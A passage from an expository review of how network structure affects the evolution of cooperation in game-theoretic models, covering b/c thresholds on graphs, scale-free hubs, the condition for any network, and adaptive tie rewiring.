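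The simulations by Fu and colleagues show this change in shape. At costs up to about half the benefit, cooperators in the snowdrift game spread as one connected cluster dotted with defectors. At higher costs the cluster broke into small branching pieces, in which cooperators had more ties to defectors than to each other. Fu and colleagues call this negative assortment, but they don't measure it with the $r$ of the assortment rule, which compares cooperators' partners with defectors' partners. Cooperators would mostly meet defectors even in a mixed population if only 30% of it cooperated. The point at which cooperation fails altogether is stronger evidence that the grid does harm.

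That point is easy to find. Write $v$ for $c/(2b-c)$, so that a well-mixed population has a share $1-v$ of cooperators. With mutual cooperation scaled to 1, a lone cooperator among defectors earns $1-v$ from each of its eight neighbours, and each of those neighbours earns $1+v$ from it. The cooperator holds its place if

$$8(1-v) \ge 1+v,$$

or $v \le 7/9$, which corresponds to a cost of 87.5% of the benefit. The simulations agree closely, and the size of the initial cluster makes no difference. In a mixed population, a rare cooperator's help is spread so thinly that the average defector hardly gains from it. On the grid all of that help goes to the eight agents whose payoffs the cooperator compares with its own. At a cost just above 87.5% of the benefit, a well-mixed population would still have about 22% cooperators, and the grid has none.

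## Numbers of neighbours and positions in fixed networks, from 2005

On a grid, a cooperator gives all its help to the few agents it competes with, so the number of those agents ought to matter. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a strikingly simple form for this dependence. Selection favours cooperation if

$$\frac{b}{c} > k,$$

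where $k$ is the average number of neighbours. The rule assumes death-birth updating, where neighbours compete to replace an agent's strategy, and weak selection, which means that payoffs only slightly change an agent's chance of winning that competition. It is most reliable when all agents have the same number of neighbours.

### Where the rule comes from

Suppose an agent has just given up its strategy, and a neighbouring cooperator and a neighbouring defector compete to pass theirs on to it. Strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, so cooperators tend to sit beside cooperators. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its $k-1$ other neighbours than the defector has among its own. It gains $b$ from that extra cooperator and loses $kc$ by cooperating with all $k$ of its neighbours. The agent that gave up its strategy had treated both alike, so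 it doesn't affect the comparison. The cooperator therefore has the higher payoff if $b > kc$.

One extra cooperator among $k-1$ neighbours amounts to an assortment of $r = 1/(k-1)$. The assortment rule would require only $b/c > k-1$. The true threshold is a little higher because two rivals for the same place always share one neighbour.

In a finite population of $N$ agents with $k$ neighbours each, the threshold becomes

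$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{N-2}{N/k-2},$$

a formula that Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, derive as a special case of a much more general result. It gives the following thresholds.

| Neighbours per agent | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 32.7 | 20.8 |
| 40 | 196 | 43.4 |
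| 50 | none | 55.4 |

Once agents have ties to half the population or more, no positive benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperation. On a complete network, where $k = N-1$, the formula gives $-(N-1)$, the same impossible condition that Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues found for a well-mixed population. A negative threshold means that selection can instead favour spite, where an agent lowers its own payoff to harm its neighbours.

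Here, "favours" means only that a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, has a better than $1/N$ chance of taking over. Take 100 agents with four neighbours each, $c = 1$ and $b = 6$, and suppose that a unit of average payoff raises an agent's reproductive rate by 1%. According to Allen and colleagues' formula, a lone cooperator then takes over about 1.2% of the time, and a lone defector among cooperators about 0.8% of the time. If mistakes are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population spends about 60% of its time in full cooperation. This clearly reverses the well-mixed result, but it is very different from the stable clusters on Nowak and May's grid.

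Under birth-death updating, where the winner of a population-wide competition replaces a random neighbour, the effect disappears. The border between cooperators and defectors now moves when one of two adjacent agents replaces the other. The cooperator at the border still has one extra cooperator among its other neighbours, worth $b$, but the defector gets $b$ from the cooperator. These benefits cancel, leaving the cooperator with costs of $kc$ that no ratio $b/c$ can offset. Assortment is still $1/(k-1)$, but it doesn't help cooperators because the agent that benefits from the cooperator now also competes with it.

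Imitation updating, in which the agent's own strategy competes with those of its neighbours, falls in between and requires $b/c > k+2$. On a ring, where $k=2$, the threshold is 4. Eshel and colleagues found the same threshold for their altruists, who also considered their own type when choosing what to copy.

### Which conventions are stable on a network

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, asked whether an established strategy can resist a small fraction of newcomers scattered over a very large network. Every agent has $k$ neighbours, with $k$ above 2, and selection is weak. Under these assumptions the population follows an ordinary replicator equation with altered payoffs. If $\pi_{AB}$ is what an A-player gets against a B-player, then the network adds $h$ to $\pi_{AB}$ and subtracts $h$ from $\pi_{BA}$. Under birth-death updating,

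$$h = \frac{\pi_{AA} + \pi_{AB} - \pi_{BA} - \pi_{BB}}{k-2},$$

and under death-birth updating,

$$h = \frac{(k+1)\pi_{AA} + \pi_{AB} - \pi_{BA} - (k+1)\pi_{BB}}{(k+1)(k-2)}.$$

A resists newcomers if $\pi_{AA} > \pi_{BA} - h$. As $k$ grows, $h$ shrinks to zero and this condition becomes the ordinary one for a mixed population.

The condition can be explained by what happens when B-players enter a population of A-players. Some of the newcomers die out by chance before payoffs have much effect, and the survivors form thin chains. The B-player at the tip of a chain has one B neighbour, and all its other neighbours play A. A is stable if the tip retreats more often than it advances. Under birth-death updating, this depends only on whether the A-player facing the tip earns more than the B-player at the tip.

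Ohtsuki and Nowak give two games in which networks reverse the result found in a mixed population. In the first, two A-players get 1 each and two B-players get 0. When A meets B, A gets 3 and B gets 2. In a mixed population B invades, because it gets 2 where most A-players get 1. If everyone has three neighbours, a B-player at the tip of a chain gets $2+2+0 = 4$, while the A-player facing it gets $1+1+3 = 5$. A is stable because B-players raise the payoffs of the A-players they need to replace.

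The second is a coordination game. Two A-players get 2 each, two B-players get 3 each, and in a mismatch A gets 0 and B gets 1. Anyone surrounded by A-players does best to follow A, and A is stable in a mixed population, but not when each agent has three neighbours. The B-player at the tip then earns $1+1+3 = 5$ while the A-player facing it earns $2+2+0 = 4$, so B, the better convention, spreads even when rare. When agents copy and have few neighbours, a convention can therefore be the best reply for everyone who follows it and still lose to a few scattered newcomers. With five or more neighbours, A is stable again under all three update rules.

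The same equations can be applied to the plain coordination game, in which matching on A pays $a$ and matching on B pays 1. All three update rules then give the same $h = (a-1)/(k-2)$. The share of A-followers that A needs in order to spread is

$$x^* = \frac{1-h}{1+a},$$

which is exactly what the assortment formula gives for $r = 1/(k-1)$. For $a = 2$ it is one third in a mixed population, 28% with eight neighbours, and one sixth with four. At three neighbours it reaches zero. In general, the worse convention stops being stable once the better one pays more than $k-1$ times as much. The choice of update rule, which decides everything in the prisoner's dilemma, makes no difference here, because neither side of a mismatch gives the other anything.

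In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs $b$ and $c$, cooperation is the only stable strategy under death-birth updating if $b/c > k$, and defection is the only stable strategy if $b/c < k$. With general payoffs, both strategies can be stable, or neither. For example, when $T=3.5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, both are stable under death-birth updating with four neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak checked their conditions in simulations of 10,000 agents on random networks with three to six neighbours each, starting with 100 newcomers, and the results agreed well with the conditions.

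The network also changes which of two stable conventions a population spends more time in. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, describe this effect with a single number, the structure coefficient $\sigma$. When selection is weak and mistakes are rare, A is the more common strategy if

$$\sigma\,\pi_{AA} + \pi_{AB} > \pi_{BA} + \sigma\,\pi_{BB}.$$

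A large well-mixed population has $\sigma = 1$, and the condition is then risk dominance. On a large network with $k$ neighbours each and death-birth updating, $\sigma = (k+1)/(k-1)$, so payoffs between agents who match count for more. In the stag hunt where two stag hunters get 2 each, hare hunting prevails in a well-mixed population as soon as it pays more than 1. On the network, it must pay more than $1 + 1/k$, which is 1.25 with four neighbours and 1.5 on a ring. Ellison's best-replying agents on a ring would end up hunting hare at any payoff above 1, so when hare hunting pays between 1 and 1.5, they favour hare while agents who copy favour stag.

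### Hubs

In most real networks, some agents have many more neighbours than others. A common model is the scale-free network of Barabási and Albert, in which new agents prefer to attach to agents that already have many ties. A few agents become hubs, while most have only a handful of neighbours. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game on such networks. Cooperation dominated over the entire range of payoffs they examined, a far wider range than on grids.

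Masuda explains in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* that hubs can sustain cooperation but not defection. For example, let $R=1$, $S=P=0$ and $T$ be slightly above 1, with payoffs summed over all neighbours. Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours, half of them cooperators.

If the hub cooperates, it earns 50. A neighbour with four ties can earn at most $4T$, so the hub has no reason to copy that neighbour. Neighbours that compare themselves with the hub tend to copy it, and as they start cooperating, the hub's payoff rises towards 100.

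If the hub defects, it starts with an even higher payoff, $50T$. Its neighbours copy it too, but each one that does stops benefiting it, and when all of them defect, the hub earns nothing. Any neighbour that still earns something from its other ties is now doing better than the hub, and the hub may copy a cooperator. On the Barabási-Albert network, hubs also tend to have ties to each other, so cooperating hubs support one another.

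The mechanism needs strong selection, because the hub is safe only when its large payoff makes its neighbours' payoffs irrelevant. It also depends on the rule for copying. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, an early reply to Santos and Pacheco, reported that the outcome on these networks varied strongly with the dynamics, which could make the topology less important.

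A more basic objection is that hubs succeed because they play more games, whether or not they play them well. If payoffs are averaged over each agent's ties, the cooperating hub in the illustration earns 0.5 and a defector with the same mixture of neighbours earns $0.5T$, so the hub loses its protection. Masuda cites two studies from 2006 which found that averaging holds back cooperation on uneven networks.

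Masuda kept total payoffs but subtracted $h$ for each of an agent's ties. This doesn't change the game between any two agents, since both lose $h$ whatever they do. It makes no difference on a network where everyone has eight neighbours, because everyone loses $8h$. On an uneven network, a hub with 100 ties loses $100h$ and an agent with four ties loses $4h$. Masuda compared a scale-free network with a random network where every agent had the same number of neighbours. Each simulation had 5,000 agents with an average of eight neighbours and ran for 5,000 rounds, with half the agents cooperating at the start.

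With $R=1$ and $S=P=0$, the advantage of the scale-free network persisted when $h$ was below about 0.24. Above that, agents with more ties earned less on average, and strategies began to spread from poorly connected agents to hubs. The scale-free network still had more cooperators up to $T=1.4$ at $h=0.3$ and up to $T=1.1$ at $h=0.6$, but the advantage was gone at $h=1$. A cost of about 1 also eliminated it in the snowdrift game.

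When $h$ was 2 or more, about half the agents were still cooperating at the end, whatever the value of $T$. This was because strategies changed slowly, not because cooperation had revived. Agents with few ties now had the highest payoffs, seldom copied anyone, and could keep their initial strategies for more than 300,000 rounds.

The success of cooperators also depends on whether their costs rise with their number of neighbours. In the usual model, a cooperating hub bears a cost $c$ for every neighbour. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* compares this with a version in which each cooperator has one fixed cost, split evenly among its neighbours. In simulations of 1,000 agents with four neighbours on average, splitting the cost gave cooperators a much larger advantage. Cooperating hubs are therefore stronger when extra ties don't add to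 their costs. Whether hubs help cooperation in a real population depends on which version is closer to the truth, and this can't be determined from the shape of the network.

Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, varied how unequal the numbers of neighbours were and found that cooperation did best somewhere between the extremes. They also report that several strategies tend to coexist in networks with equal positions, while in very unequal networks the whole population tends to settle on one, much as in a coordination game.

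### A condition for any fixed network

Ohtsuki and colleagues' derivation relies on equal positions, and simulations of hubs cover one network model at a time. Allen and colleagues found an exact condition that applies to every connected network under weak selection, including networks where some ties are stronger than others. (When selection is not weak, no efficient general method can exist unless P = NP.)

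Their method traces where each agent got its strategy. An agent copied one of its neighbours, which had earlier copied one of its own neighbours, and so on. Followed backwards in time, this history is a random walk across the network. If the walks from two agents meet, both agents got their strategy from the same source. Let $t_n$ be the average time until two such walks meet, when they start from the two ends of an $n$-step random walk. It also measures how long agents $n$ steps apart spend playing different strategies. Selection favours cooperation if

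$$b\,(t_3 - t_1) > c\,t_2.$$

The condition compares a cooperator with an agent two steps away, because under death-birth updating two agents compete when they share a neighbour.

- $t_2$ reflects how long the rival defects while the cooperator pays the cost.
- $t_1$ concerns the cooperator's own partners. The smaller it is, the more of the time they cooperate too.
- $t_3$ concerns the rival's partners, three steps from the cooperator. The larger it is, the less help the rival gets when the cooperator is cooperating.

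The difference $t_3 - t_1$ therefore measures how much more help reaches the cooperator than its rival. When everyone has $k$ neighbours, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the three times as $t_1 = N-1$, $t_2 = N-2$ and $t_3 = N + N/k - 3$. With 100 agents and four neighbours each, these are 99, 98 and 122, so the threshold is $98/23$, or about 4.3, as in the table above.

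On a star, one hub has ties to all the other agents, and they have none to each other, so every step leads from the hub to a leaf or back. A three-step walk therefore ends at the same kind of position as a one-step walk, $t_3$ equals $t_1$, and no ratio is high enough for cooperation. (Star-shaped clusters could survive on Segovia-Martin's random network because his agents always copied the neighbour with the highest payoff.) Small changes to the star make cooperation possible. If a tie joins the hubs of two large stars, the threshold is 2.5. If instead the leaves of a single large star form linked pairs, it is 8. Joining the hubs of many large stars to each other lowers it to 1.5, which is below the average number of neighbours, about two.

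Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperation is favoured for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, generated by ten different models. In 29% of the networks no positive ratio was enough, and in the rest the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours. Applying the original rule, that the ratio must exceed the number of neighbours, to this average therefore makes cooperation look easier than it is on uneven networks. Even knowing how many neighbours each agent has isn't enough to determine the threshold, since some six-agent networks match in this respect but have different thresholds.

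This result seems to contradict Santos and Pacheco's because the assumptions differ, and unequal positions don't promote cooperation on their own. Allen and colleagues' main analysis uses average payoffs and weak selection, so hubs lack the large total payoffs and the power to impose their strategy that made them effective in Santos and Pacheco's simulations.

Strong ties help cooperation. Suppose every agent has nine neighbours, and one tie of each agent is $w$ times as strong as the other eight, both for playing and for copying. In a large population the threshold is $(w+8)^2/(w^2+8)$, which is 9 with equal ties and only 3 with $w=10$. The threshold approaches 1 as $w$ grows, and at 1 any cooperation that produces a net benefit can succeed. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) describes this in terms of an "effective degree". An agent that has nine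 neighbours but spends most of its time with one of them has, in effect, only a few. Allen and colleagues' earlier paper shows this with observations of zebras and wild asses. The animals' networks behave like well-mixed populations if every observed association counts equally, but they can support cooperation if close ties are given more weight.

### Where the first cooperator starts

The condition assumes that the first cooperator appears at a random place, so by itself it doesn't identify the best place. Allen and colleagues' calculations give the baseline when payoffs have no effect. Under death-birth updating, a new strategy's chance of taking over is then proportional to the number of neighbours its first carrier has, because an agent with more neighbours competes for more vacancies but gives up its own strategy no more often than other agents. In a network of 100 agents with four neighbours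 on average, a new strategy takes over 5% of the time if its first carrier has 20 neighbours and 0.5% of the time if its first carrier has two.

Birth-death updating reverses the order, and the agent with two neighbours has ten times the chance of the agent with 20. Hubs are vulnerable because they have many neighbours that can overwrite them.

These chances are the same for a first defector as for a first cooperator, so a good position doesn't favour cooperation over defection. But the differences between positions are large compared with the effect of weak selection, which raised a cooperator's chance only from 1% to 1.2% in the earlier example. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* finds that a first cooperator with more neighbours is still more likely to take over under weak selection. Someone trying to introduce cooperation into a population with death-birth updating would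 therefore have a better chance by starting with a hub.

*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) adds that the critical ratio alone is not enough to compare two networks. The ratio marks where selection begins to help cooperators, but not how much it helps them beyond that point. A network with a lower critical ratio may therefore still give a cooperator a smaller chance of taking over at a particular $b$ and $c$.

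*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the method to games that can change over time, on networks with unequal ties. It again finds a critical ratio of benefit to cost, but the calculation must follow three random walks as well as two, probably because an agent's payoff in a changing game depends on combinations of strategies and is no longer the sum of each partner's contribution.

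### How far networks depart from the mixed outcome

By the late 2000s many published results seemed to conflict, and the studies differed in game, network and update rule all at once. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, tried to separate these influences. They set $R=1$ and $P=0$ and varied $S$ from $-1$ to 1 and $T$ from 0 to 2, which covers the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. For each of 1,681 payoff combinations they ran 100 simulations of 10,000 agents. They compared grids with four, six and eight neighbours against two baselines, a well-mixed population and a random network of the same degree. Agents had equal or nearly equal positions in all these networks, so the study did not test the effect of hubs.

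On grids with six or eight neighbours, the direction of the effect depended on the game and, for two of the three games, also on how agents copied.

| Game | Compare with one random neighbour, copy only if it earned more | Always copy the best-paid neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Much more cooperation than in a mixed population | Almost full cooperation |
| Snowdrift | Less cooperation | More cooperation |
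| Prisoner's dilemma | Almost no effect | More cooperation |

With $S=-0.65$ and $T=0.65$, stag hunting spreads in a mixed population only if more than 65% of agents hunt stag, so a population that starts with half ends up all hunting hare. On the eight-neighbour grid, the same starting share led instead to everyone hunting stag, even when each agent decided whether to copy by comparing itself with one random neighbour.

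Roca and colleagues attribute this to chance local differences in the starting population. Some stag hunters start with more than 65% stag hunters among their neighbours, and they convert the others. On a grid with many triangles, a new convert is also tied to other members of the group, so it has stag hunters around it and the group can keep growing. In the snowdrift game, cooperators who cluster in this way raise the payoffs of nearby defectors, which breaks up the group.

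In this account, clustering is the important feature of a grid. The four-neighbour grid has no triangles, and its results were close to those of a random network with four neighbours. The grids with six and eight neighbours have clustering of 40% and 43%, and their results differed greatly from those of the matching random networks. Rewiring about 1% of the ties at random, which adds shortcuts but keeps most triangles, hardly changed the populations' final states.

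The comparison also casts doubt on the usual explanation for the snowdrift result, the branching shape of the clusters. Roca and colleagues object that Nowak and May's payoffs lie on the border between the two games, where nothing in the payoffs changes abruptly. But Nowak and May's agents copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, while Hauert and Doebeli's compared themselves with a random neighbour. When Roca and colleagues used the same update rule for both games, the effects near the border were similar.

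Copying the best-paid neighbour succeeds because it involves no chance. On the eight-neighbour grid, a straight front of cooperators advances along its whole length whenever $T - S$ is below $5/3$. A small block of cooperators is enough to start such a front, so their initial share hardly matters. In terms of $b$ and $c$, the condition is $b/c > 4$, which can be compared with the other thresholds for agents with eight neighbours.

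| Update rule | Ratio $b/c$ needed |
|---|---|
| Copy the best-paid neighbour, on a grid | 4 |
| Probabilistic copying in Fu and colleagues' simulations, on a grid | about 6.7 |
| Death-birth, weak selection | 8 |
| Imitation, weak selection | 10 |
| Birth-death, weak selection | no ratio is enough |
| Comparison with one random neighbour, weak selection | no ratio is enough |

Roca and colleagues found that the order in which agents updated made little difference under most rules. When agents copied the best-paid neighbour, it mattered mainly in one corner of the snowdrift game. Huberman and Glance had shown in 1993 that cooperation in one of Nowak and May's games collapsed if agents updated one at a time, but this was an exception. Running time was a more serious problem. An earlier survey by Hauert had stopped after 48 rounds, while populations of the size it used need well over 1,000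 to settle.

Weaker selection brought the grid much closer to the mixed population in every game, because the small payoff differences spread out and blurred before clusters could form. This limits the significance of the $b/c > k$ rule. With eight neighbours and death-birth updating, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equations still predict full defection whenever $S$ is below $-1/7$ and $T$ is above $8/7$, which covers about 73% of the prisoner's dilemmas that Roca and colleagues considered.

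## Breaking and replacing ties with defectors, from 2006

On a fixed network, a cooperator with a defecting neighbour can accept the loss or start defecting itself. If ties can change, it can also look for a better neighbour. In two models from 2006, the speed at which agents replaced their ties could determine whether cooperation or defection took over. Two earlier models had also let agents choose their partners, and both produced surprising networks.

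### Learned partners and cooperating leaders

Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (2000), let stag hunters and hare hunters learn whom to visit. Each agent gives every other agent a weight, initially 1, and visits others with probabilities proportional to their weights. After a visit, each agent adds its payoff to its weight for the other. Two stag hunters get 1 each, a hare hunter always gets 0.75, and a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets nothing. A stag hunter's weights for hare hunters therefore never grow, and it gradually stops visiting them.

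Skyrms and Pemantle prove that if nobody changes strategy, stag hunters eventually visit only stag hunters, and hare hunters only hare hunters. Hare hunters get 0.75 from anyone, so they have no reason to prefer their own kind. But stag hunters stop visiting them while other hare hunters continue, which strengthens the ties between hare hunters from both sides. The final network looks like a result of homophily, though no agent prefers partners like itself.

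They then let agents occasionally switch to whichever strategy had done better in the previous round. With a switching probability of 0.1, 22% of simulations ended with everyone hunting stag and the rest with everyone hunting hare. With a probability of 0.01, 71% ended with everyone hunting stag, because stag hunters had time to find each other first. When the starting weights were 1,000 instead of 1, agents learned so slowly whom to visit that fewer than 1% of runs ended in stag hunting. (In a well-mixed population with these payoffs, stag hunting spreads only if more than 75% already hunt stag.)

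Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership* (2001), studied a prisoner's dilemma in which only defectors look for new partners. Each of the 10,000 agents copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, as in Nowak and May's model. If a defector had a neighbour with a higher payoff than its own, it also had a probability $p$ of replacing each of its ties to other defectors with a tie to a random agent. With $R=1$, $P=0.1$, $S=0$, an average of eight neighbours and 60% cooperators at the start, the shares of cooperators after 300 rounds were as follows.

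| $T$ | Fixed random network | Changing network ($p=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 90% | 98.9% |
| 1.35 | 58% | 98.8% |
| 1.55 | 38% | 98.8% |
| 1.75 | 3% | 98.3% |
| 1.95 | 1% | 96.2% |

Defectors search for cooperators to exploit, but often become cooperators as a result. When a defector forms a tie with a well-connected cooperator, it copies that cooperator if the cooperator earns more than anyone else the defector knows. The cooperator then has one more cooperating neighbour and earns still more. At $T=1.75$ the best-connected cooperator, which Zimmermann and colleagues call the leader, ended up with 57 ties on average, compared with 13 for the best-connected defector. Leaders act like the hubs of fixed scale-free networks, but here they emerge because agents search for new neighbours.

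In the final state, defectors had no ties to each other and had a higher average payoff than cooperators. Cooperation survived anyway because the neighbour with the highest payoff for an exploited cooperator to copy was another cooperator. Following these links from one cooperator to another with a higher payoff eventually leads to a leader.

Defection can spread along the same links. If a leader acquires a defecting neighbour who earns more, the leader starts to defect, and so do the cooperators who copy it. Such collapses happened repeatedly in some simulations with slow rewiring and a high $T$, and a few could end in full defection. In another simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues waited for a steady state at $T=1.75$ and $p=0.05$ and then made the leader defect. Cooperation collapsed and swung widely before it recovered. A change of strategy by an ordinary agent usually had only a brief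 effect.

### Payoffs weighted by ties

These results came from simulations. In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* (2006), Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak solved a case exactly by assuming that ties form and break so quickly that they reach a balance before anyone changes strategy.

Suppose a missing tie between an agent of type $i$ and one of type $j$ forms at rate $\alpha_i\alpha_j$, and an existing one breaks at rate $\gamma_{ij}$. Let $\varphi_{ij}$ be the share of time that such a tie exists. In balance, ties form as often as they break, so $\alpha_i\alpha_j(1-\varphi_{ij}) = \gamma_{ij}\varphi_{ij}$, and

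$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_i\alpha_j}{\alpha_i\alpha_j + \gamma_{ij}}.$$

An agent collects a payoff from another agent only while the two have a tie. Its total payoff is therefore what it would get by playing everyone all the time, with each payoff multiplied by the corresponding $\varphi$. In this model, agents also compare themselves with random members of the population when they consider copying, so the changing network behaves exactly like a well-mixed population playing a different game.

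Take $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, and suppose that ties between cooperators exist 90% of the time and all other ties 30% of the time.

| Payoff to the row agent | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ | $0.3 \times 0 = 0$ |
| Defect | $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ | $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$ |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game. Cooperation now earns more than defection among cooperators, but defection still earns more among defectors, so both are stable conventions. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, cooperators earn $2.7x$ and defectors earn $1.5x + 0.3(1-x)$. These are equal at $x = 0.2$, so cooperation spreads if more than 20% cooperate and dies out if fewer do.

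Cooperators win here by having more partners. Among cooperators, a defector gets 5 from each tie while a cooperator gets 3, but the defector has only a third as many ties. If agents compared their average payoff per tie, defectors would do better at every value of $x$. The result therefore depends on agents comparing total payoffs, as does the success of hubs on fixed networks. Totals make sense if each tie is an extra opportunity, but less so if an agent with few partners can spend more time with each.

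The required share of cooperators also depends on how often ties between defectors exist. If they exist 90% of the time, like ties between cooperators, the rule is homophilic and the required share rises from 20% to 43%. If defectors never have ties to each other, cooperators earn more at any share above zero. This difference disappears with the $b, c$ payoffs, where mutual defection has a payoff of zero, so the number of ties between defectors can't affect anyone's payoff. In the model of Pacheco and colleagues, avoiding defectors and preferring one's own strategy therefore have the same effect on a $b, c$ game. Their numerical example is mildly homophilic, since ties between two defectors exist 33% of the time and ties between a cooperator and a defector exist 17% of the time.

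For the $b, c$ game, write $\rho = 1 - \varphi_{CD}/\varphi_{CC}$, which is zero if cooperators have ties to both types equally often and 1 if they have none to defectors. Cooperation becomes a stable convention when $\rho b > c$, and it then spreads above a share of

$$x^* = \frac{(1-\rho)\,c}{\rho\,(b-c)}.$$

The condition looks like the assortment rule, $rb > c$, but rare cooperators can spread under that rule and can't here, because even the most selective cooperators have few cooperating partners when few cooperators exist. With $b=3c$ and ties to defectors a third as common as ties between cooperators, cooperators need a starting share of 25% to spread.

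Shortening the life of ties between cooperators and defectors may also help cooperation less than one would expect. Suppose these ties last half as long as ties between two cooperators. If ties between cooperators exist half the time, $b/c$ must exceed 3 for cooperation to be stable. If ties between cooperators exist 90% of the time, ties to defectors re-form so quickly that they still exist 82% of the time, and $b/c$ must exceed 11.

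Pacheco and colleagues checked the theory in simulations of 100 agents with $b=2c$. The required share of cooperators was a little over a third, and half the agents cooperated at the start. When ties changed quickly, cooperation took over in nearly every run. When ties changed very slowly, it failed, as it would in a well-mixed population, because everyone initially had a tie to everyone else. The outcome differed noticeably from both predictions only within a roughly tenfold range of relative speeds. The same tie rates had an even larger effect on a snowdrift game in which about a third of a well-mixed population would cooperate. In that game, fast-changing ties made cooperation the better choice whatever the share of cooperators, so a single cooperator could take over.

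### How fast is fast enough

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, studied the intermediate speeds more closely. They started with 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators, and gave each agent 30 neighbours. Sometimes a random agent compared its total payoff with a random neighbour's and might copy that neighbour, and at other times a tie came up for review.

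1. Each of the two agents is satisfied if the other cooperates. If both are satisfied, they keep the tie.
2. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay. The agent with the higher payoff is more likely to get its way, with a probability given by the Fermi rule.
3. If both defect, both want to leave. One of them always does, and again the one with the higher payoff is more likely to be the one that moves on.
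4. The agent that leaves forms a new tie to a random neighbour of its old partner.

Cooperators and defectors both try to get away from defectors, so the rewiring is defector-avoiding. The main parameter is the rewiring speed $W$, the number of tie reviews for each time an agent considers copying a neighbour.

With $b=2c$ and 30 neighbours, defection took over at low speeds, but cooperators eliminated defectors once $W$ exceeded about 4. On a fixed network with that many neighbours, the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues would require $b$ to exceed $30c$. At about $W=4$, cooperation also won in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt for all the payoffs Santos and colleagues examined.

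A speed of 4 is modest. The network has 15,000 ties, and the agents review about 4,000 ties in the time they take to make 1,000 copying decisions, or one each on average. An agent would therefore typically consider copying nearly four times before a particular tie came up for review. The critical speed was higher when agents had more neighbours, because they had more bad ties to replace.

It was also higher when payoffs had more influence, partly because the agent with the higher payoff is more likely to win a dispute over a tie. Suppose $c=1$ and a cooperator and a defector each have 15 cooperating and 15 defecting neighbours. The cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 30. In the main simulations, payoffs had so little influence that the cooperator would still get away from the defector 46% of the time. If payoffs had more influence, the low payoffs of exploited cooperators would make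 it harder for them to leave.

Every agent starts with the same number of ties, but rewiring soon makes these numbers unequal. They are most unequal near the critical speed, where only a few cooperators survive for much of a run. Agents who leave defectors keep forming ties with these few, who become hubs. At higher speeds, more cooperators survive and share the new ties, so the numbers stay more equal. Since agents compare total payoffs, a cooperating hub is hard to displace. Santos and colleagues think these hubs help cooperation win when rewiring is only just fast enough.

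Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, let agents differ in how readily they try to replace ties. In one set of simulations, cooperators and defectors each had a fixed readiness. Cooperation did better when defectors were slow to replace ties and worse when cooperators were slow. But even when cooperators never tried to replace a tie, rewiring by defectors led to more cooperation than a fixed network did. They attribute this to the unequal networks that defectors produce as they search for new partners, much as in the model of Zimmermann and colleagues.

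In other simulations, agents who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied that neighbour's readiness to rewire. Defectors who rewired quickly had an advantage at every level of temptation. Cooperators who rewired quickly had a strong advantage only when $T$ was between about 1.8 and 2.1, where neither strategy won easily. At lower temptations, cooperators soon had mostly cooperating partners, so quick cooperators had few ties to replace. No tie involving a defector satisfies both sides, so a defector always has ties that it or its partner wants to replace.

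### Where new partners come from

Defectors in Zimmermann and colleagues' model can find a new partner anywhere in the network, while agents in the Santos model look only among the neighbours of the partner they are leaving. The models differ in too many other ways for us to isolate the effect of search range by comparing their results, but some of its consequences follow from the rules alone.

Local search can't split the network. Suppose Ann drops Bob and forms a tie to Carol, one of Bob's other neighbours. Any path that used the old tie can now go through Carol instead. The only extra rule Santos and colleagues needed was that nobody may lose their last tie. With global search, Ann's new partner could be anyone, so dropping Bob might remove the only link between two parts of the network. Repeated global rewiring can therefore fragment the network, especially if agents also prefer partners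 similar to themselves.

Local search also favours agents who already have many ties. An agent with 60 neighbours can be found through any of them, so on a random network it is about twice as likely to be found as one with 30. Global search gives every agent the same chance, but the leaders in Zimmermann and colleagues' model still gain neighbours, because the defectors who find them start cooperating and keep their ties to them.

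The effect on cooperators' chances of finding each other is less clear. If 10% of agents cooperate, a global search finds a cooperator 10% of the time. A local search does better if more than 10% of the abandoned defector's other neighbours cooperate. Santos and colleagues expect this because defectors look for cooperators too. Two cooperators with the same defecting neighbour can then meet through it. But copying has the opposite effect, because a defector's neighbours often copy it. Local search should therefore help most when agents replace ties often relative to how often they copy.

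### When ties change for other reasons

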